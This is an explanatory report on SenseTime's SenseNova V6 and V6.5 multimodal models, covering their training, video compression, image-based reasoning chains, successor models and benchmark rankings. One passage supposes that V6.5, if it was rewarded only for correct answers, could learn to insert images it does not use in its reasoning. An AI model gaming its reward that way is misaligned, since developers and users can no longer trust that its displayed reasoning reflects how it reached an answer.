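# SenseTime's SenseNova V6 and V6.5 multimodal reasoning models

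## What are SenseNova V6 and V6.5, and why did SenseTime build them?

SenseNova V6 and SenseNova V6.5 are large AI models that the Chinese company SenseTime released in April and July 2025. SenseTime presents each as a single model that reasons over text, images and video together. They belong to the company's SenseNova family of large models, called Ririxin (日日新) in Chinese. The name means roughly "new every day" and comes from the *Great Learning*, an ancient Confucian text. Xinmin Evening News' *商汤发布第六代大模型* (2025) describes the name as fitting for a product line that had released a new version every three or four months.

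SenseTime made its name in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded the company in 2014 with the computer scientist Xu Li and others. Xu is now its chairman and chief executive. Its early products recognised faces, detected objects and analysed medical images, and its customers have included several Chinese police departments. In 2023 it moved into generative AI, systems that produce text or images on request. The title of its Japanese advertisement *画像認識のトップから生成AIの世界へ* (2024) describes the move as going from the top in image recognition to the world of generative AI. The United States has penalised SenseTime over the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The Commerce Department cut it off from many American suppliers in 2019, as Axios' *Scoop* (2021) recounts, and the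 Treasury barred Americans from trading its securities, as U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* announced. SenseTime's *Company Statement* (2021) rejected the accusations behind the Treasury's ban as unfounded.

### How a multimodal model is put together

A large model is a neural network with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text, images or video in small units called tokens, and customers pay by the token. An ordinary language model handles only text, while a multimodal model also takes in images, audio or video. To process images, it needs a visual encoder, which turns them into tokens or vectors (lists of numbers). The main network, called the backbone, then processes these together with the words of the user's question.

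A company can build a multimodal model by attaching a separate vision model to a finished language model, or by training one model on several kinds of input together. Companies call the second kind "native multimodal", though they use the term loosely. SenseTime's 2024 advertisement listed a language model, SenseChat, with several hundred billion parameters, and a separate multimodal model, SenseChat-Vision, with 30 billion. With V6, the company claimed that one native model did both jobs. Lin Dahua, a co-founder and SenseTime's chief scientist for large models, told Xinmin Evening News that the older approach suffers from a "seesaw effect", in which training that improves a model's handling of one kind of input makes it worse at another.

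V6 is also a mixture of experts (MoE), a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The computation needed for an answer depends on how large that share is, but SenseTime's launch announcement gave only the total number of parameters. Buyers can learn little from that figure about what V6 takes to run.

Models built for hard problems write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Developers improve these chains with reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The steps are usually words, even when the question is about a picture. In an interleaved image-text chain of thought, some steps are images. For example, a model working on a geometry problem might redraw the figure with an extra line and continue from there. SenseTime made interleaved chains the main novelty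 of V6.5.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Chinese uses one word, 推理, for both inference and reasoning, and SenseTime's English texts sometimes swap the two. In the V6 announcement, SenseTime promises the lowest "reasoning costs" in the industry, which makes sense only as the cost of running the model. The V6.5 announcement makes the opposite mistake, using "inference capabilities" in a sentence about stronger reasoning. These swaps can mislead readers who compare SenseTime's claims with those of other companies.

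A model has open weights if anyone may download its parameters and run it. Several of SenseTime's 2026 models fit that description.

### V6, April 2025

SenseTime launched V6 on 10 April 2025 (China Daily, *SenseTime unveils large model SenseNova V6*, 2025) at a Tech Day with events in Shanghai, Shenzhen and elsewhere. In its announcement, SenseTime (2025) described the base model as a native multimodal mixture-of-experts model with over 600 billion parameters. It could write chains of thought up to 64,000 tokens long and analyse ten-minute videos, whereas earlier models could handle only short clips.

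SenseTime released V6 Reasoner alongside the base model and compared it with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both of which also reason at length before answering. V6 Omni is a lighter model for live interaction through text, sound and images. SenseTime tuned it for role-play, translation, guiding tourists, reading picture books aloud and explaining mathematics. Users can point a finger at part of a page and ask about it. The V6 family also includes Pro and Turbo versions.

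The demonstrations mainly used everyday scenes. Staff gave V6 a clip from the detective cartoon *Conan*, and it summarised the plot, then went through the footage second by second. It cut fight scenes from the video game *Black Myth: Wukong* into a highlight reel and added commentary. It read a child's handwritten mathematics and gave guidance on the specific mistake. A humanoid robot made by Fourier, running SenseTime's model, identified two bottled drinks and recommended the mineral water over the cola to someone who wanted to lose weight. Xinmin Evening News, which reported these scenes, explained the interest in pointing and looking by saying that people in conversation rarely give full instructions and often just point at something and ask what it is.

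SenseTime's example for businesses was using V6 to check health insurance claims for missing documents and for prescriptions that the patient did not need. The text, the layout of the form and the scanned image all matter in this task, which is probably closer to what paying customers want than the *Conan* clip.

SenseTime also released a preview of a new SenseChat app that let the public use V6 with text, images and video in one place. The company announced RMB 100 million (roughly US$14 million) in vouchers for customers in fields such as robotics and AI-generated content, to cover expert advice, model training and the testing of finished systems. Because the vouchers subsidized SenseTime's own services, they were also a way to attract customers.

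Lin Dahua said that SenseTime would raise the video limit from ten minutes to an hour within the year. Xinmin Evening News reported that SenseTime had trained V6 partly on Chinese-made chips. The newspaper gave no figure for their share, and SenseTime said it would keep adapting its systems to both imported and domestic chips.

### V6.5, July 2025

SenseTime launched V6.5 less than four months later, at its own forum at the World AI Conference, an annual trade and policy gathering in Shanghai. China Daily's *Chinese AI company SenseTime unveils embodied intelligence platform Wuneng* (2025) dates the forum to 27 July. SenseTime (2025) listed three improvements: stronger reasoning, through chains of thought that include images; a redesigned architecture that gave more performance for the money; and better performance as an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps without a person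 directing each one.

That last item mattered most for Raccoon, SenseTime's assistant for office work. In the 2024 advertisement, Raccoon was a coding assistant for languages such as Python and Java. At the July forum, SenseTime relaunched it as an agent that ran on V6.5. The company's main example was a messy Excel file with merged cells, missing values, nested tables, embedded charts and pictures from elsewhere. Raccoon was supposed to work out how the parts related, ask the user to confirm key information where needed, and write a full analytical report. SenseTime also presented editions for schools and financial firms.

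Xu Li told the forum that SenseTime aimed to turn AI from a tool into "a core engine of productivity". The Excel example makes this vague slogan more concrete, since the user would hand over the job and check the result instead of doing it with the software's help. At the same forum, SenseTime introduced Wuneng, a platform that supplies robots with perception, navigation and speech. A humanoid robot gave a slide presentation about a historical television drama and took questions on it.

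### Xu Li's case for multimodal models

On the day V6 launched, Xu gave a more general reason for building such models. Cao quotes him in *Chinese AI firm SenseTime bets on multimodal models* as saying that the industry's first strategy, adding parameters, had "hit a wall", and that "we've nearly exhausted all text data that can be collected from the internet". That strategy relied on the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably as developers increase parameters, training data and computation. A bigger model needs more text to learn from, so without more text, extra parameters bring smaller and smaller improvements.

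He put it more cautiously to Xinmin Evening News. He said some people expect the human text on the internet to run out in 2028, but a model trained on all of it would still have more to learn, because a great deal of knowledge is in images, video and 3D data. He added that, judging by how people learn, learning from several kinds of input is more effective than learning from one, even when the amount of knowledge is the same.

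Images and video contain information that text leaves out. People rarely write down how a cup tips before it falls, how far a chair stands from a table, or where the signature goes on a crowded form. Robots and programs that read scanned insurance claims need this kind of knowledge. Xu's argument is sound for those uses, and would be even if the supply of text were unlimited.

It is much less clear that pictures can replace the missing text. Video files are large, but most of their content is repetitive. SenseTime says V6 can compress ten minutes of video into 16,000 tokens, about 27 per second, and keep the essential meaning. That figure applies to answering questions, not training, but it suggests that a large video archive holds far less new information than its size implies. A model could also learn a lot from video about how objects move without getting any better at law or algebra.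 Xu's comparison with human learning makes it plausible that training on video would help with those subjects, but does not show that it does.

A developer short of human-written text can also generate more text by machine, without turning to images. SenseTime was already using machine-generated data. It trained V6 to reason partly on chains of thought that AI agents had generated and checked, and it had used large amounts of synthetic data for SenseNova 5.0 a year earlier.

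SenseTime's history explains the strategy better. The company launched the first SenseNova models in April 2023, two years before Xu's remarks about exhausted text. DataFunSummit's *SenseTime Unveils Multimodal ‘SenseNova’ Large Model System and Its Industry Applications* records that it was already describing an approach with vision at the core and language joined to it. At the launch of SenseNova 5.0 in April 2024, Xu was still saying that SenseTime "remains guided by the Scaling Law", as quoted in China Daily's *SenseTime unveils latest large model SenseNova 5.0, full-stack large model matrix*. Xu therefore reversed his view of scaling within twelve months, while the company kept its commitment to vision.

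In July 2025, SenseTime co-founder Lin Dahua called multimodality "the only way to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full breadth of human ability) in GMT8 Press' *Interview with Lin Dahua, co-founder of SenseTime* (2025). He said SenseTime could offer a robot platform because of its many years in computer vision and its work with hardware makers. SenseTime's *SenseNova 6.5 Upgrades AI from a Tool to More Human-Like Interaction* also presents multimodal perception as a requirement for AGI. This view may be right, but after a decade of work on images, SenseTime would have had good commercial reasons to hold it either way, since vision was where it could hope to stand out among the many Chinese language models.

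SenseTime's history does not explain why it put images and video at the centre of its flagship only with V6, in 2025. SenseNova 5.0 mainly improved knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding, which mostly involve text, although China Daily also reported high scores for its multimodal model. Worry about the supply of text could account for the shift, as could the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, which SenseTime chose to compare V6 against. The evidence does not show which mattered more.

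### Releases from SenseNova 5.0 to November 2026

After V6.5, SenseNova splits into a numbered line, which continues with versions 6.7 and 6.8, and the U series, which combines image understanding and image generation.

- 23 April 2024: SenseNova 5.0, a mixture-of-experts model.
- Between April 2024 and April 2025: SenseNova 5.5, the version against which SenseTime measured V6's progress in reasoning.
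- 10 April 2025: SenseNova V6, with V6 Reasoner and V6 Omni.
- 27 July 2025: SenseNova V6.5, with the new Raccoon.
- April 2026: SenseNova U1, with open weights; the technical report, *SenseNova-U1* (2026), came out in May.
- By May 2026: SenseNova 6.7 Flash-Lite, a light agent model and the subject of Gasgoo's *SenseTime Launches Next-Generation Lightweight Multimodal Agent Model; Token Consumption Drops 60%*.
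- July 2026: SenseNova-Vision, an open model for tasks such as object detection and 3D reconstruction, according to TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources SenseNova-Vision unified vision model* (2026).
- 18 July 2026: SenseNova U1 Pro, which SenseTime announced at that year's World AI Conference, as Qianlong's *大模型范式里程碑！商汤科技旗舰级“SenseNova U1 Pro”正式发布* (2026) reported.
- August 2026: SenseNova U1.5 Lite, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output* (2026).
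- September 2026: the production version of U1 Pro, which TechNode's *SenseTime releases SenseNova U1 Pro image model with up to 8K output* (2026) covers.
- 2 November 2026: the official version of SenseNova 6.8 Flash, an agent model for office and design work, by the date in TechNode's *SenseTime launches SenseNova 6.8 Flash for office and design workflows* (2026).
- 17 November 2026: SenseNova Loop-9B, a small open model that takes in text and images, according to TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026).
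- 24 November 2026: SenseNova U1.6, an open model that can check and correct its own images, as Yicai's *商汤发布并开源SenseNova U1.6* (2026) reported.

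## How do the models reason over text, images and video?

V6 reasons in words, while V6.5 can also use images as steps in its reasoning. SenseTime has only outlined both methods, mostly in its launch announcements.

### How V6 learned to write long chains of thought

Models learn to write long chains of thought partly by imitating examples. SenseTime trained V6 on "over 200B" of multimodal examples. Neither the company nor STCSM, Shanghai's science and technology commission, which repeats the figure, gives a unit, but it is almost certainly tokens. Two hundred billion examples of 100 tokens each would total 20 trillion tokens, nearly six times what SenseTime used in the main training stages of a later model, SenseNova-U1. Two hundred billion tokens would be enough for about three million chains of the maximum length, 64,000 tokens, or many more shorter ones.

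People could not write that much by hand, so SenseTime had several AI agents write and check the chains. In a typical arrangement, one agent solves a problem, another compares the result with a known answer or looks for faulty steps, and only the chains that pass become training data. SenseTime does not say which models it used as agents or what they checked. If the agents checked only final answers, some chains in the data reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and V6 learned to imitate those too. Two agents built on the same model may also misread an image in the same way, in which case the check would miss the error.

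SenseTime followed this with reinforcement learning on image and text tasks of different difficulty. Difficulty affects how much the model learns from a task. In a common form of this training, the model attempts a question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above their average. If each attempt is simply right or wrong and the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p). The variance is largest when p is 1/2 and zero when p is 0 or 1, so the model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves. SenseTime has not said how it sorted V6's tasks. For U1's reasoning data, *SenseNova-U1* reports keeping examples of intermediate difficulty, "where learning is most effective".

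V6's training also used several reward models, which are networks that score the model's answers. One scorer is rarely enough for mixed tasks, because a program can check a mathematics answer against a key, but a description of a photograph needs a judge. Using several scorers can create conflicts, as SenseTime's researchers later found when they trained U1 to generate images. The scorer for beauty tended to favour dark backgrounds and did little to improve the accuracy of text in the image. For the next version, described in *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), they trained separate expert models for beauty, text, infographics and editing, then trained a single model to imitate them. V6's rewards may have conflicted in similar ways, but SenseTime has not discussed any such conflicts.

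### Fitting ten minutes of video into 16,000 tokens

V6 first puts a video's frames, sounds, speech and any subtitles into one sequence ordered by time, so that a line of dialogue sits beside the frames in which a character speaks it. It then compresses the sequence in several rounds and filters it by content. SenseTime does not describe the filter, but filters of this kind usually keep more tokens where the picture changes and fewer where a shot stays still.

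V6 compresses video heavily. Ten minutes at 25 frames a second is 15,000 frames, so 16,000 tokens allow roughly one token per frame. U1, by comparison, uses one token for each patch of 32 × 32 pixels, or about 2,000 tokens for a 1920 × 1080 frame. At that level of detail, V6's 16,000 tokens would cover about eight frames. With 512 × 512 frames, they would cover 62, or about one every ten seconds.

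The soundtrack also has to fit. Ten minutes of speech at 150 words a minute is 1,500 words, or perhaps 2,000 tokens of text, which is an eighth of the total.

SenseTime advertises "full-framerate analysis", which can be true in the sense that V6 takes in every frame before compressing the video, but V6 cannot keep the detail of every frame. A visual token is a long list of numbers and can carry more information than a word, but one per frame is still very little. The compressed version can probably keep the people in a scene, what they do and the order of events. It is likely to lose a phone number that appears for half a second, exact positions and the number of times someone repeats a quick movement. Losing these details matters little for summarising a cartoon but would matter to an insurer studying footage of a car crash.

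It is also unclear whether V6 filters the video before or after it reads the user's question. If it filters first, it may discard a detail needed to answer the question, and later reasoning cannot recover it. A system could avoid this by going back to the original footage, but SenseTime does not say that V6 does so. At the same rate of compression, the hour of video that Lin Dahua promised would take 96,000 tokens.

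### Images as reasoning steps in V6.5

At the launch of V6.5, SenseTime argued that most multimodal models are weak at graphical and spatial problems because they reason mainly in language. Gu's *Let's Think in Multimodality* illustrates this with a physics problem about two positive charges and one negative charge. A person can find the direction of the force by sketching arrows, while a model that works only in words has to keep track of every direction in prose.

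Geometry has the same difficulty. In an example invented for this report, a figure shows two horizontal lines with a point P between them. One segment runs from P up and to the left to the upper line, and another runs down and to the left to the lower line. The segments make angles of 40° and 35° with the rightward direction of the upper and lower lines, respectively. The task is to find the angle between the segments at P.

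The usual method is to draw a third horizontal line through P, which splits the angle there into two parts. Because the lines are parallel, the upper part is 40° and the lower part is 35°, so the answer is 75°. A text-only chain can also reach this answer, but the model must track which side of each line every angle is on, and a slip can easily produce 5° or 105°. In an interleaved chain, the model proposes the extra line in words, redraws the figure with the line added, and then reads the two smaller angles from the new figure. However, a badly drawn line would make every later step unreliable.

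SenseTime could not produce enough of these chains by hand. Its researchers first designed a set of seed examples based on how people think. They used these to teach V6.5 the basic pattern of mixing words and images through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on worked examples. The model then went through several rounds of reinforcement learning. In an article about the V6.5 Pro version, SenseTime calls the process a loop of "generation-verification-learning". The company reports particular improvement in mathematics, coding, chart analysis and operating on-screen interfaces.

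It is much harder to check that the drawing helped than to check that 75° is correct. If the scoring rewarded only correct answers, V6.5 could have learned to add pictures that it doesn't use in its reasoning. SenseTime could test for this by removing the images from the chains, or replacing them with wrong ones, and seeing whether accuracy falls, but it has not published such a test.

SenseTime has not explained how V6.5 makes the images either. The model might write code that another program turns into a drawing, use an editing tool to crop or mark the original picture, or generate the pixels itself. Code would suit the geometry problem best, because a program can draw an exactly parallel line. Generating the pixels directly would be more flexible for scenes that are hard to describe in code, but less exact.

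Multimodal models in general remained weak at spatial reasoning after V6.5. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Lin Dahua co-authored, reports that they still show "surprising deficiencies in spatial intelligence".

### A smaller encoder and a deeper backbone

For V6.5, SenseTime also made the visual encoder much smaller and the backbone deeper and narrower. Depth is the number of layers each token passes through, and width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. In a standard network without experts, the number of parameters grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so halving the width leaves room for about four times as many layers at the same total size.

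A large encoder processes an image through many layers before the model combines it with text. The backbone receives only the encoder's final output, so it cannot recover details the encoder left out. A small encoder passes the image on earlier, when the tokens still carry simple features such as edges and positions. The backbone then does more of the visual processing, in layers where the words of the question can draw on the image. A deeper backbone gives the text and image more layers in which to interact.

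The design has drawbacks. A small encoder contributes less ready-made visual knowledge, so the backbone has to learn more. A deep, narrow network is also harder to run quickly on chips built to do many calculations at once, because its layers have to run in order. SenseTime says V6.5 was still more efficient overall than V6. It doesn't give the size of the encoder or backbone in either model.

### What SenseTime has not published

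SenseTime does not appear to have released a technical report on V6 or V6.5. The most basic missing number is how many of V6's 600 billion parameters are active for each token. This share varies widely between models. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 billion active parameters out of one trillion for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 17 billion out of 109 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. With the same shares, V6 would have 19 billion or 94 billion active parameters, a fivefold difference in computation per token.

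SenseTime has not disclosed the computing power it used to train either model. In its annual results, SenseTime (2026) reported that its whole computing platform has a capacity of 40,400 petaflops, or about 40 billion billion calculations a second, but that platform serves many projects and outside customers.

SenseTime also hasn't published ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or change one component and measure the effect. V6.5 differed from V6 in training data, reinforcement learning and architecture, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from including images in the reasoning chains.

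### The designs that followed

SenseTime has been far more open about its later models. In December 2025, it announced NEO, an architecture developed with S-Lab at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (SenseTime, 2025). NEO uses a thin layer, rather than a separate visual encoder, to turn patches of pixels directly into tokens, which enter the same network as the words. Each token carries a position in time, height and width. A text token can use only the tokens before it, as in an ordinary language model, while the tokens of one image can all use each other. SenseTime trained NEO's visual abilities on 390 million pairs of images and text, which it says is a tenth of what comparable models needed. The company released open versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

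NEO understands images but does not generate them. Most systems that do both use a visual encoder to understand images and a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to generate them. SenseTime's *NEO-unify* removed both components in March 2026, and U1 is a larger model built on that design.

U1 turns each patch of 32 × 32 pixels into one token. With three colour values per pixel, a patch contains 3,072 numbers. The 8B version represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so it could in principle keep all the information in the patch. The larger mixture-of-experts version uses only 2,048, so it must compress the patch. U1 has separate parameters for understanding and for generating images, about 8 billion of each in the 8B version, but both sets work on the same sequence. U1 can therefore use what it has computed from the earlier text and images when it generates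 a new image.

To learn to generate, U1 practises removing noise. Training mixes a clean image x with random noise ε according to the formula

z = t·x + (1 − t)·σ·ε

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean image, and σ adjusts the amount of noise to the image's size. U1 sees z and predicts x. To draw something new, it starts from noise and moves towards its own predictions step by step. This took 100 runs of the network per image until SenseTime's researchers trained a faster version that needs 8.

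The researchers trained U1 on about 3.45 trillion tokens before its final round of reinforcement learning. They first adapted a finished NEO model, then trained the parameters for image generation while keeping those for understanding frozen, and finally trained both together. The paper gives the learning rates, number of steps and data mixture for each stage. It also reports ablations, including a test of whether understanding and generation help each other. SenseTime has published nothing comparable for V6.5.

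U1 drew each patch separately at the last stage, so neighbouring patches did not always match, and large images could show seams or a faint grid. In U1.5, the researchers arranged the tokens in a two-dimensional grid and enlarged it in stages, with layers in between that pass information between neighbouring patches. They also raised the maximum resolution to 4K.

SenseNova Loop-9B-Preview, which SenseTime announced in October 2026, is designed to add depth without adding parameters. According to TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources 9-billion-parameter AI model that reuses layers for deeper processing* (2026), it runs one block of 24 layers twice. Tokens pass through 48 layers of computation, but the model stores parameters for only 24. This saves memory but not computing time. V6.5 also has a deeper backbone, but there is no evidence that it reuses layers. Loop-9B-Preview accepts text and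 images but produces only text, so it would need code or another tool to add a drawing to its reasoning.

### In what sense were V6 and V6.5 "native"?

In January 2025, before V6 existed, SenseTime presented its SenseNova Unified Large Model as a breakthrough in "native multimodal training". SenseTime's summary of an essay by Lin Dahua defines a native model as one that already combines text and images during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. V6 and V6.5 were native by this definition, though SenseTime is the only source for how it trained them.

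The definition covers training, not architecture. When SenseTime announced NEO, it credited V6 with native fusion training and V6.5 with "early fusion at the encoder level". It said that only NEO had completely abandoned the usual modular structure of visual encoder, connecting layer and language model. V6.5 clearly still had an encoder, and V6 probably did too. SenseTime also called NEO the industry's first usable native vision-language model, eight months after describing V6 as native.

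| Model | Separate visual encoder | Can it put images in its reasoning? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| V6 | Probably | Apparently not | Undisclosed |
| V6.5 | Yes, smaller than before | Yes, by an undisclosed method | Undisclosed |
| NEO | No | No | An existing language model |
| U1 | No | Yes, it generates the pixels | A trained NEO model |
| U1.5 | No | Yes, it generates the pixels | A trained understanding model |
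| Loop-9B-Preview | Not reported | Not by itself | Not reported |

An and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, use a different definition. They exclude models that attach encoders to a frozen language model. They accept "mid-fusion" models, which keep separate encoders but feed them into a backbone that handles text and images jointly, and "early-fusion" models, which have no separate encoders. V6.5 would most likely count as mid-fusion, although SenseTime uses the words "early fusion". V6 might too, but too little is known about it to be sure. An and colleagues limit their comparison mainly to open models and those with detailed technical reports. They include U1 but leave out V6 and V6.5.

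The boundary between native and modular models is loose, and closely related models can fall on both sides. An and colleagues count Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and the Chinese model InternVL-3.5 as native, while SenseTime uses their predecessors, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3, as examples of the modular design that NEO replaced. A very strict definition of "native" would also exclude U1, because its language ability comes from a model already trained on text.

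U1's design is poor evidence of V6.5's design, because SenseTime uses the SenseNova name for quite different systems. Cai and colleagues, for example, built the SenseNova-SI models on Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and ByteDance's Bagel. The documented connection between V6.5 and U1 is that most of the data for one stage of U1's training, which taught it to understand images and text, came from SenseTime's internal V6.5 datasets.

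## How well do they perform, and who measured it?

SenseNova V6.5 Pro led a public ranking of multimodal models in September 2025, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. By February 2026, it was fifth on private questions from the same evaluator, 11 points behind the leader. V6 had also topped the public ranking, but it finished well below the leaders when researchers at the University of Hong Kong tested it.

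### SenseTime's own comparisons

SenseTime published its launch scores as charts and described them loosely. Cao reported that Xu Li cited TableBench, a benchmark of questions about data tables, when he said that V6 beat GPT-4o at fact-checking, numerical reasoning, data analysis and visualisation. GPT-4o was easy to beat by then, because OpenAI had released it eleven months earlier and it does not write a long chain of thought before answering.

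The comparison with reasoning models matters more but has weaker support. SenseTime wrote in its V6 announcement that "in independent evaluations" the model had surpassed o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in both multimodal and language reasoning, but it named neither the evaluator nor the tests. Xu's claim, as Cao reported it, covered only multimodal reasoning.

SenseTime also wrote that V6 ranked first in China in multimodal reasoning "when benchmarked against GPT-o1". The quoted phrase probably translates 对标, a Chinese business term for taking a rival as the standard to match, which does not imply that V6 scored higher. For video analysis, SenseTime named "Gemini 2.5 Turbo" as the rival, but it may have meant Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers who tested Google's models later in 2025 listed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash but no Turbo, a name OpenAI had used for some of its own models.

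In the V6.5 announcement, SenseTime described the model's reasoning as "on par with" Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but wrote under a chart that it was "surpassing" both. Both descriptions could be true if V6.5 had a very small lead, or if it won some tests and lost others. SenseTime also claimed that V6.5 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o at multimodal interaction.

SenseTime tested Raccoon, its office agent, on tasks from its own customers. It reported that Raccoon matched Claude Opus 4, scored well above OpenAI's o3, and was close to 100% accurate in date calculations, data matching, mathematics and spotting anomalies. Real customer tasks are a good test of an office product, but SenseTime did not say how it chose them, how many it used, or whether the rival models had the same software tools as Raccoon. It also said Raccoon's education edition cut "academic anxiety" by 40%, but did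 not explain how it measured anxiety or which students it compared.

### First place on public questions

The ranking that V6.5 Pro led comes from OpenCompass, the evaluation platform of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *VLMEvalKit*, describe the software behind it, and they have kept adding results to the paper. The overall score is the average of eight public tests, each on a scale from 0 to 100. These were the results as of 17 September 2025:

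| Test | What it covers | V6 Pro | V6.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench v1.1 | General ability | 88.0 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| MMStar | General ability, with questions chosen to limit leaks into training data | 73.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 | 75.7 |
| MMMU | Exam questions in many subjects | 70.4 | 77.0 | 74.7 | 81.8 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 76.9 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 81.9 |
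| HallusionBench | Hallucinations and visual illusions | 67.1 | 66.7 | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| AI2D | Diagrams | 89.2 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 89.5 | 88.5 | 86.2 | 80.7 |
| MM-Vet | Open-ended questions | 88.2 | 89.4 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| **Average** | | **80.4** | **82.2** | **80.1** | **79.9** |

Many of the questions are multiple choice. The software searches the model's answer for the letter or text of an option, and if it finds none, a language model picks the option closest in meaning. According to SenseTime, OpenCompass also uses CircularEval, which asks each question several times with the options in a different order and gives credit only if the model is right every time. With four options, a guesser has a 1 in 4 chance of passing an ordinary question but only a 1 in 256 chance of passing all four versions.

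On MM-Vet, by contrast, GPT-4 marks the answers by how closely they match a reference answer. Marks given by a language model can depend on an answer's style as well as its content, and both SenseNova models had their largest lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on this test. Without MM-Vet, V6.5 Pro still comes first among these four models, but its overall lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.0. V6 Pro, which led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.3 points overall, falls slightly behind it.

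A two-point lead on these tests is also weak evidence of general ability. BlueLM-2.6-3B, with only 3 billion parameters, averaged 78.4, ahead of GPT-5 mini and within 1.5 points of GPT-5. The questions had been public for some time, so it seems more likely that developers had learned to do well on these particular tests than that small models had caught up with much larger ones by late 2025.

The table is more useful for comparing V6.5 with V6. Most of the improvement was on two tests, MMMU and MathVista, where V6.5 Pro gained 6.6 and 5.9 points. It scored slightly lower than V6 Pro on three others, including reading text in images. These results fit SenseTime's description of V6.5 as mainly an upgrade in reasoning. They are weaker evidence that reasoning with images helped, because *MME-CC* (2025), a benchmark paper from ByteDance and Nanjing University, criticises both MMMU and MathVista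 for relying too heavily on reasoning in text.

OpenCompass ranks models separately on visual reasoning, using their average score on six public tests of mathematics and logic. In November 2025, ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL led with 73.3, followed by GPT-5 with 72.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 72.5. No SenseNova model was in the top ten. V6.5 Pro may not have taken part, or it may have scored below the tenth-placed model's 56.8. Its high MathVista score does not show which, because the tenth-placed model scored 80.9 on MathVista but did badly on most of the other tests.

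OpenCompass is a separate organisation from SenseTime, but the two may be connected through one researcher. *VLMEvalKit* lists a Dahua Lin among its many authors, and SenseTime's chief scientist has the same name. This is not evidence of favouritism. Anyone with paid access to V6.5 Pro could rerun the tests, because the software and questions are public.

### Fifth place on private questions

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer trains on similar ones, so OpenCompass also keeps a set of unpublished questions. It buys access to commercial models through ordinary channels and refuses access keys from their developers, which makes it harder for a company to supply a special version of its model for the test.

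In May 2025, when V6 Pro led the public ranking, Seed1.5-VL came first on the private questions with 59.85. OpenCompass reported in *Seed1.5-VL登顶,国产闭源模型弯道超车* that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-4.1 took the next four places. V6 may not have entered. OpenCompass asks interested developers to apply, and only four of the 75 ranked models were Chinese models available solely through a paid service.

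V6.5 Pro came fifth in the private ranking that Duan and colleagues report for February 2026. It scored 55.61, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro (63.19) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (63.05).

| Category | V6.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General perception | 49.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
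| Spatial understanding | 34.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 31.5 |
| Charts and infographics | 58.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Reasoning | 51.25 | 66.25 | 63.75 | 51.25 | 45.62 |
| Creative writing from images | 89.67 | 78.73 | 75.44 | 91.97 | 82.57 |
| **Overall** | **55.61** | **66.62** | **65.41** | **55.16** | **51.55** |

V6.5 Pro was best at creative tasks, such as writing a travel journal from a photograph, where it beat Gemini by 11 points. Its biggest weakness was general perception, which includes counting animals and naming objects. It trailed Gemini by 25 points in that category, which is surprising because SenseTime is a computer-vision company.

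V6.5 Pro's narrow win over Claude Opus 4.6 may have little to do with ability. Claude matched or beat V6.5 Pro in every category except general perception. OpenCompass noted in its 2025 report that this category includes questions about who is in a picture, and that some models, including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, refused to answer some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 may have lost points by refusing similar questions.

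Fifth place is a respectable result for a model launched seven months earlier, since most of its rivals were newer. Those newer models could explain V6.5's fall from first place, so the fall does not show that it was trained on the public questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which V6.5 beat in September, are not in the February top ten.

### SuperCLUE's rankings of Chinese models

SuperCLUE is a Chinese evaluation organisation that ranks language models and multimodal models separately. On 28 May 2025 it published a language ranking in which V6 Reasoner scored 62.96 and tied with Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro for first place among Chinese models. V6 Reasoner also scored highest among Chinese models on agent tasks. SenseTime (2025) gave no scores for the foreign models.

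SenseTime combined this result with V6 Pro's lead on OpenCompass and announced "dual firsts". Earlier in 2025, it had ranked first in both language and multimodal rankings with the same model, which supported its case for handling language and images in one system, but in May it needed V6 Reasoner for language and V6 Pro for images. The announcement is also unclear about who measured the results. Its opening sentence credits SuperCLUE with both, while a later one attributes the multimodal result to "data from Hugging Face". Hugging Face only hosts that ranking, which OpenCompass maintains.

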